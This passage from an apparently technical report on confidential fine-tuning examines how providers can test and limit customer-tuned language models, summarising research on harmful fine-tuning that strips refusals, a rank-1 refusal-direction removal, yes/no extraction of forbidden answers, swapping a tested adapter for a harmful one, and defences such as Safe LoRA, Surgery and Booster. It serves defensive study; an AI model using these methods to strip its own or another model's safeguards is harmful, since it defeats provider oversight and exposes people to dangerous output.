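The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Liang and colleagues took their measurements on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, in a server with 629 GB of memory. A customer with a machine like that could probably tune a small public model without help and would not need Zama's protocol.

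### What a passing score shows

A passing score shows that the committed model assigns high probability to certain refusals after certain questions. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the score as a broader guarantee of safety.

The score can look good even if the model rarely refuses. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens, and the model gives the first one a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.99. The later tokens are easy to predict because the model has already read the start of the refusal. The average loss per token is

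(3.00 + 29 × 0.01) / 30 ≈ 0.11,

which looks excellent. But when the model writes its own answer, it starts with this refusal only one time in 20. The provider can reduce the problem by scoring just the first few tokens, which zkLLMPoT allows. Even then, the model might start with a refusal and go on to give the instructions.

The test can also wrongly flag a model that does refuse harmful requests. An insurer's model might refuse in the insurer's house style, and would then give the provider's standard refusal a low probability. Testing several wordings would help, but each adds to the work. Liang and colleagues say that choosing the accepted range for a new task requires a separate set of calibration examples.

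An average loss over many questions can hide a few serious failures. If the loss is 0.38 on 297 questions and 12 on the other three, the average is about 0.50, even though the model almost never gives the expected refusal to those three. People can also ask more than once. If a model refuses 95 percent of the time, someone who asks ten times has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one answer that is not a refusal.

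The test also covers only the questions the provider thought of, so it would probably miss a backdoor. The parties could run Bulut's comparison of outputs on shares to look for one, because the models only have to process fixed answers. They would then have to either give the list of changed words to a language model, which could reveal something about the data, or use Bulut's simple script, which found fewer backdoors.

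### Test questions that spy on the customer

A provider could use the test to find out what is in the training data. A model tends to have unusually low loss on text it has memorised, and Liang and colleagues suggest using their protocol to detect memorisation. For example, a provider could submit a sentence saying that a named patient has a certain disease and see how much probability the hospital's model assigns to it.

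In zkLLMPoT, the hospital sees the sequences before it proves anything and can refuse to continue. It cannot see the provider's questions if the provider keeps them secret in MPC. As with a secret classifier, an independent body could approve the questions beforehand and publish a commitment to them. The parties could also reveal a verdict instead of the score.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

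A certificate applies only to the weights that the customer committed to. A dishonest customer could pass the test with a harmless model and then use another.

A provider that hosts the model can prevent the customer from changing it after the test. In Rho and colleagues' design, the encrypted adapter stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can use the same ciphertexts to run the test and to answer later questions. If the parties hold the adapter in shares, they need tags or a commitment to ensure that the customer has not changed its share since the test.

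*SecP-Tuning* needs a stricter rule, because the customer keeps the tuned prompt and resubmits it, in shares, each time it uses the model. The provider could demand proof that the resubmitted prompt is the one that passed testing. It would also need proof that the rest of the input consists of embeddings of real tokens, because otherwise the customer could add a second, harmful prompt after the approved one. The provider can insist on both proofs because the customer cannot use the prompt without the secret base model.

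Sometimes the customer hosts the model for other people, as a hospital might with a chatbot for patients. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes an evaluation certificate that includes a hash of the model's weights. Anyone who doubts that a later answer came from the tested model can ask the host to prove that a model with the same hash produces it.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs for individual answers from a commercial service. The host publishes a commitment to its model and then proves that a random sample of the calculations behind each answer was correct. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, took 450 seconds on a graphics card.

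This system would be a weak defence against a swapped adapter. Song designed it to catch companies that save money by secretly running a cheaper model, and by default it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. An adapter that changes only a few matrices might stay below that limit. Lowering the limit to 10 percent would take about 6.6 times as much proving work.

The two kinds of proof also do not cover exactly the same version of the model. zkLLMPoT tests a copy with its weights rounded to integers, while services usually run the model in floating-point arithmetic. Song points out that the two versions can diverge on long texts, or when two tokens are almost equally likely. The hospital would need further evidence that they behave alike.

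Like Arc's audits, these proofs protect people who want to check the model they are using, but they do not restrain someone who has removed a model's safeguards for their own use.

Nobody can force a customer who holds a complete model to use the version that passed the test. With Zama's protocol, the customer can prove that a harmless adapter earned an excellent score, then run a harmful one on its own computer. The provider could refuse to continue training until the customer passes a test, but it could not tell from the ciphertexts whether the proof was for the adapter it was helping to train.

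## Limiting what the training can change

A provider that cannot read the training data can still limit what the training can change. For example, it can let the tuned model answer only "urgent" or "routine", or keep most of the weights fixed. The same limit applies to every customer, so the provider can apply it without looking at the data.

An honest customer may weaken a model's refusals by accident, while an attacker chooses training examples knowing which limit the provider uses. A method that works well against accidents may fail against an attacker, and researchers have tested many of these methods only on accidents or unsophisticated attacks.

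### Labels instead of text

The strictest limit is to let the model output only labels. VeilTune's classifiers already work this way. Training on ten bomb recipes might ruin such a classifier, but its users would still see only "positive" or "negative".

However, the labels can still be wrong, as they were when Lelle's backdoored classifier let hostile inputs through.

If the base model is a capable chatbot, an attacker could also assemble text from labels by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first letter of a forbidden answer comes before N, until each character is identified. Five questions can distinguish 32 characters, so a 1,500-character answer would take about 7,500 questions. The provider can make this harder by fixing the wording around the user's input and limiting the number of questions.

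The limit works only if the provider runs the model, because a customer who holds the adapter for a public chat model can attach the model's usual output layer and get text again. The limit does not reduce a classifier's accuracy, but a model limited this way cannot write letters for an insurer or summaries for a hospital.

### How small an adapter can be and still remove refusals

Suppose a provider allows LoRA of rank 4 in the last eight blocks of RoBERTa-large, and only on the query and value projections, two of the matrices in each attention layer. Each has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, so its A and B together hold 4 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 8,192 numbers. The whole adapter has

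8 × 2 × 8,192 = 131,072

trainable numbers, about 0.04 percent of the model's 355 million. It is tempting to think that such a small adapter cannot do much harm.

RoBERTa does not refuse requests, but experiments on chat models show that adapters of about this relative size can remove refusals. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, using a rank-8 adapter on only the query and value projections. The adapter had about 4.2 million parameters, or 0.06 percent of the model's size. After training, the share of harmful test questions that the model answered without refusing rose from 3 to 96 percent.

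Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, went further and let training change only the last layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves about 426,000 trainable numbers, or 0.005 percent of the model. After an attack using 100 harmful examples, the model refused at most 3 percent of harmful requests, down from at least 92 percent. The attack also removed most refusals in three of the five other models. The other two, both OLMo models, still refused 66 to 96 percent of harmful requests.

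The models that stopped refusing did not always give harmful answers. Llama Guard rated 45 to 62 percent of the restricted Llama model's answers unsafe, compared with 93 to 98 percent when training could change every layer. It rated at most 3 percent of the restricted Qwen2.5-14B model's answers unsafe. A very tight limit may reduce the harm, but a provider would have to test this on its own model.

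A low rank doesn't rule out the damage either. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that found a single direction in a model's internal state that controls refusal. Let u be a column of numbers of length 1 that points in this direction, and let W be a weight matrix that adds to the internal state. An attacker can stop W from adding anything along u by replacing it with

W − u(uᵀW).

The change is a column multiplied by a row, so a rank-1 adapter can represent it exactly, with B = −u and A = uᵀW. Training may produce a different solution, but even the strictest limit on rank, rank 1, would allow this one.

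*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a 2025 setup in which a single rank-1 adapter caused emergent misalignment, meaning that training on narrow bad advice made the model behave badly on other topics. The paper questions how robust the effect is. The adapter in that setup has a scaling factor of 256, so even small numbers in A and B can change the model a lot. A provider that limits rank therefore has to fix the scaling factor and the learning rate too.

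A low rank may still reduce accidental damage. In tests on image generators, *SPQR* (2025) compared ranks of 4, 8 and 16 and found that harmless fine-tuning weakened safety more at higher ranks. Language models may not behave the same way.

### Freezing the layers that matter for refusal

If refusal depended on particular parts of a model, a provider could freeze those parts and train the rest, but early attempts at this were discouraging. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) tried freezing the neurons most important for safety during training on Alpaca instructions. This worked only with ten training examples and more than half of the neurons frozen. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) offers the explanation that, when the most important safety weights are frozen, harmful training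 changes other weights that affect safety about as much.

Lee and colleagues ran a more thorough test on six models in October 2026:

1. They trained each model on 100 harmful examples, which removed its refusals.
2. They ran the damaged model alongside the original and copied the original's internal state into one layer of the damaged model at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusals came back when they copied the state at about layer 15.
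3. They froze all the layers up to about that depth, 18 of the 32 in Llama, and repeated the attack on the original model.

The attack still worked. Llama refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests, and none of the other models refused more than 4 percent. The researchers now had to copy the state at layer 27 or 28 to restore Llama's refusals, so the damage had moved to the layers that training could still change. Freezing made the answers less harmful, though the effect varied widely. Llama Guard rated 23 to 63 percent of OLMo-2-13B's answers unsafe, down from about 90 percent, but the figure for Llama stayed at about 90 percent.

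VeilTune trains only the last eight blocks, but this limit is unlikely to protect a model's refusals. Lee and colleagues removed most refusals from five of the six models by training only the last four layers, and from all six by training only the first four.

Freezing worked much better against harmful examples included by accident. When five of 100 training examples were harmful, Llama with its first 18 layers frozen still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests, compared with at most 10 percent without freezing. It also kept nearly nine-tenths of the usual improvement on the customer's task, measured by how well it predicted the reference answers. With 15 harmful examples, however, it refused only 8 to 14 percent of harmful requests, so an attacker can get around freezing by including more of them in the training data.

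### Projecting the weight change

Safe LoRA limits the direction of the weight change. For each adapted matrix, it starts from

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned,

the difference between the weights after and before safety training. Hsu and colleagues assume that changes along the directions in V preserve safety. Safe LoRA therefore projects the customer's update, ΔW = BA, onto those directions:

ΔW → CΔW, where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

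and ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. This C is a fast approximation of the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. The method changes only the layers where

⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖) < τ.

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the update and its projection, and τ is a threshold. For example, if an update is (3, 4) and the only safe direction is (1, 0), the exact projection is (3, 0) and the cosine is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. With τ at 0.7, the method would replace the update with (3, 0), but with τ at 0.5 it would leave the update unchanged.

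Hsu and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 examples of summarising dialogues. With τ set to 0.35, projection changed about 11 percent of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The share of harmful questions answered without a refusal fell from 45 to 9 percent, while the summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, projection changed about 35 percent of the layers and reduced the share of harmful questions answered from 21 to 10 percent. When none of the training data was harmful, projection lowered Llama-3's summary score by 1.4 points.

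These results are good, but it is doubtful that safety has directions of its own. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. The main directions of V made training more effective on both useful and harmful data. They also trained models on maths problems mixed with 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along those directions. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing these directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, with about the same gain in safety.

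*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. When the safety training itself uses LoRA, its changes are almost at right angles to the model's main directions. The measured overlap was usually below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 when safety training changed all the weights. This helps explain why such safety training does little damage to a model's other abilities, but it does not show that later harmful training would leave the safety changes intact.

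Some of Safe LoRA's benefit may come from making the update smaller. Lee and colleagues applied a similar projection to every adapted matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, which reduced the update to 8 to 17 percent of its original size. After two ordinary attacks, this brought refusals back to 80 to 96 percent. Shrinking the update by the same amount without changing its direction brought them back to 28 to 78 percent, so direction did matter. But after two attacks designed to defeat a different repair, projection and shrinking worked equally well, restoring refusals to 92 to 98 percent. With the threshold τ at 0.5, however, the projection restored almost no refusals after the ordinary attacks.

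Neither of those special attacks targeted the projection itself, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method may be able to get around it. If both versions of the model are public, a customer can practise privately by training on different examples, applying C and keeping the examples that still do damage afterwards. It would be unwise to rely on projection against such a customer until somebody has tested this attack.

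Those attacks were designed to defeat a repair that removes the two strongest patterns from the update and needs no V. After short training runs on the attention layers, the repair brought refusals back to between 76 and 100 percent in four models. It worked less well after longer training. After eight passes through the data with a larger adapter, Llama recovered only 35 percent of its original refusal rate. One attack defeated the repair completely by adding a penalty to the training objective to spread the update over many patterns. A fine-tuning customer cannot add such a penalty, but might find data with a similar effect.

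Removing patterns can also erase improvements that an honest customer paid for. When Lee and colleagues removed just enough patterns to restore refusals in a model trained on mixed data, the model kept only 28 percent of its improvement in how closely its answers matched the reference texts, though it kept almost all of its improvement in predicting them. A newer method, *CSULoRA* (2026), calculates a corrected adapter directly from the trained one. In tests where a small fraction of the data was unsafe, it substantially reduced harmful answers while keeping most of the benefit of training.

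### Changing the training objective

During fine-tuning, a provider can also teach the model to refuse harmful requests, most simply by adding safety examples that show such refusals. Hsu and colleagues tested one version, SafeInstr, for comparison with their own method. Adding ten safety examples to 100 harmful ones reduced the share of harmful questions that Llama-2 answered without refusing from 96 to 1 percent. In the summarising test, SafeInstr lowered the task score by only half a point.

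When Hsu and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 Alpaca instructions, adding ten safety examples lowered the share only from 87 to 80 percent. The provider should therefore add safety examples in proportion to the size of the customer's dataset, which it usually knows. An attacker might still get around them by pairing the same requests with compliant answers, or by writing harmful requests in a style that the safety examples do not cover. The provider can make this harder by keeping its examples secret.

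*Surgery* adds a penalty based on the model's attention. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which divides its attention among the tokens in a text. Many heads give a surprisingly large share to one token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. *Surgery* measures the average attention that head h gives to the sink, once on harmful requests with harmful answers and once on harmful requests with refusals. The first average minus the second is d_h. Training then minimises

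f(w) + λ × (1/H) × Σ max(0, d_h),

where f(w) is the usual loss on the customer's data, H is the number of heads and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a head gives the sink 60 percent of its attention on harmful answers and 50 percent on refusals, d_h is 0.1 and adds to the penalty. If the figures are the other way round, it adds nothing.

The idea comes from the observation that more heads had a positive d_h as the share of harmful training data rose. The paper contradicts itself about whether switching those heads off made the model more or less harmful, so the explanation is less certain than the test results.

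For the main tests, the researchers mixed 100 harmful examples with 900 maths problems and trained all the weights for five passes. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to new harmful requests that a moderation classifier judged unsafe.

| Model | Harmful score, ordinary training | Harmful score, *Surgery* | Maths accuracy, ordinary training | Maths accuracy, *Surgery* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
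| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 27.6 | 8.9 | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 27.3 | 8.2 | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 27.3 | 11.3 | 90.7% | 89.7% |

The best of six rival methods had a harmful score of 14.8 on Llama. *Surgery*'s score hardly changed when the harmful share of the data doubled to 20 percent. *Surgery* lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on a dataset for sorting news articles by topic.

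These tests do not show how *Surgery* would perform against a customer who submits only harmful examples, or who chooses examples that keep the penalty low. The tests also changed all the weights, while most confidential designs train an adapter. The method also depends on the provider's settings. With a learning rate ten times higher, the harmful score rose to 23.3 and maths accuracy fell to 6.2 percent.

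Other defences used during training have similar gaps. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) compared three of them, and none was effective across all the attacks, tuning methods and tasks tested. SaLoRA, for example, preserved safety well during harmless fine-tuning but offered only partial protection against poisoned data. Asif and Amiri report better results for their own method, RefusalGuard, which kept refusal rates high in tests where ordinary LoRA training on harmful data pushed them below 30 percent.

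### Hardening the model before the customer arrives

Some defences change the model's original safety training, so that later harmful training makes slower progress. The provider does this once, on its own readable data, and encrypting the customer's data does not interfere with it.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate the attack. Let f(w) be the model's loss on refusals and h(w) its loss on harmful answers. Booster minimises

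f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖)].

The expression in brackets is how much one training step of size α on harmful data would reduce the harmful loss. If a step would reduce the loss from 2.0 to 1.4, the bracket is 0.6. Keeping it small while the model learns to refuse makes harmful examples have less effect on the model. RepNoise, another defence of this kind, pushes the model's internal response to harmful text toward random noise, so that less information remains for harmful training to use.

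Huang and colleagues tested both defences on Llama-2-7B, with 1,000 customer examples that mixed film reviews with harmful material. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of the customer's data | Ordinary safety training | RepNoise | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.9% | 20.7% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 45.6% | 14.2% |
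| 20% | 61.7% | 55.5% | 25.5% |

The tuned models judged film reviews correctly about 93 percent of the time with or without a defence. But Booster's protection weakened as the customer supplied more data. When the customer supplied 2,500 examples, 10 percent of them harmful, the model gave harmful answers to half of the harmful requests.

Other researchers have had worse results with Booster. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced a newer defence called PATCHER. In one set of attacks, 31 percent of harmful requests succeeded with PATCHER, 45 percent with ordinary training and 64 percent with Booster. In some LoRA tests, Booster also left the model worse at maths than ordinary training did. The researchers had an interest in showing that PATCHER was better, but their results differ so much from Booster's original tests that both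 are hard to rely on.

Longer attacks make these defences less effective. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences, including Booster, to four models, then trained them on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful after the attack than before it. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the highest of three learning rates, the defended models ended up almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one. One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr-7B from becoming very harmful, but that model had already lost much of its general ability before the attack.

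*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) let the attacker tune the training settings as well. It tested 21 open models, including five with published defences, using up to 40 combinations of settings for each attack. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while lowering the score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

Unlike a fine-tuning customer, the attackers in both studies had the model's weights and controlled the training. A provider can fix the learning rate and the number of passes, and can cap the total number of training steps so that a customer gains nothing by uploading more examples. Hardening should therefore last longer in a service than on a downloaded model. How much longer is uncertain, because even the modest attacks in Booster's original tests succeeded once the data contained enough harmful examples.

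### Who can enforce a limit

In Rho and colleagues' design, the provider runs the training, so it can freeze any weights and add safety examples or a penalty to any step, and the customer cannot prevent this.

In VeilTune, both parties run an agreed program that sets which weights can change, the rank, the number of steps and the objective. As with the data check, this binds a dishonest customer only if the protocol has malicious security. Even then, the customer runs the first 16 blocks alone, so it can submit numbers that no real text would produce. This gives an attacker a wider choice of training inputs, but it does not unfreeze any weights.

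With Zama's protocol, the customer updates the adapter on its own, so it can use a higher rank than agreed, adapt more matrices or leave out the safety examples. A proof of training such as VeriLoRA could enforce the agreed adapter and update rule, but every step would need a slow proof. *SecP-Tuning* allows slightly more control, because the servers can fix the length of the tuned prompt. A prompt of fifty tokens, each with 1,024 numbers, gives the customer 51,200 numbers to adjust. The customer still chooses them with its own optimiser, so it can ignore any penalty.

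None of these limits binds a customer who trains a public model on their own hardware. Hardening might slow the customer down, but they can train for as long as they like or choose a model that nobody has hardened.

### What each limit adds to the protocol

The estimates below are for VeilTune and the adapter with 131,072 numbers. They assume 8 bytes per number and leave out malicious security.

| Limit | Extra work for each job |
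|---|---|
| Ten permitted labels | Nine comparisons per answer, or less than 4 KB of traffic per party |
| Lower rank or more frozen layers | None, and training becomes cheaper |
| Projecting every matrix | Almost none, because each party can do it alone |
| Projecting only below a threshold | About 1 MB of traffic per party, once |
| Safety examples equal to 10% of the data | About 10% more training |
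| *Surgery*'s penalty | Up to three times as much training |
| Hardened base model | None |

Projection takes little work because C(BA) = (CB)A, so the parties only have to multiply B by C. If both versions of the model are public, C is public too, and each party can multiply its own share of B without exchanging messages, apart from any needed for rounding. The threshold test requires multiplying secret numbers together, so the parties have to announce masked versions of A and B, a total of 131,072 numbers, or about 1 MB. This is negligible compared with the gigabytes of traffic that a single forward pass requires. If C is secret, projection requires more traffic, but the parties still do it only once, after training.

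Public safety examples don't need to be hidden, so the parties can run the frozen blocks on them once, in readable form, and reuse the results. The last eight blocks use the adapter, which is secret, so everything the model calculates with it is secret too. Those blocks therefore take about as much work for a public example as for one of the hospital's notes.

In each step, *Surgery* processes a batch of harmful answers and a batch of refusals as well as a batch of the customer's data, so the work could triple if the batches are the same size. The increase may be much smaller, since training without encryption took only about a quarter longer (0.24 hours instead of 0.19). The penalty itself adds little. The last eight blocks of RoBERTa-large have 128 attention heads, and one comparison for each takes about 55 KB per step.

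Hardening adds no computation to a customer's job because the provider has already done it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Booster made safety training take about 3.4 times as long (1.86 hours instead of 0.54), but the provider can use the resulting model for every customer.
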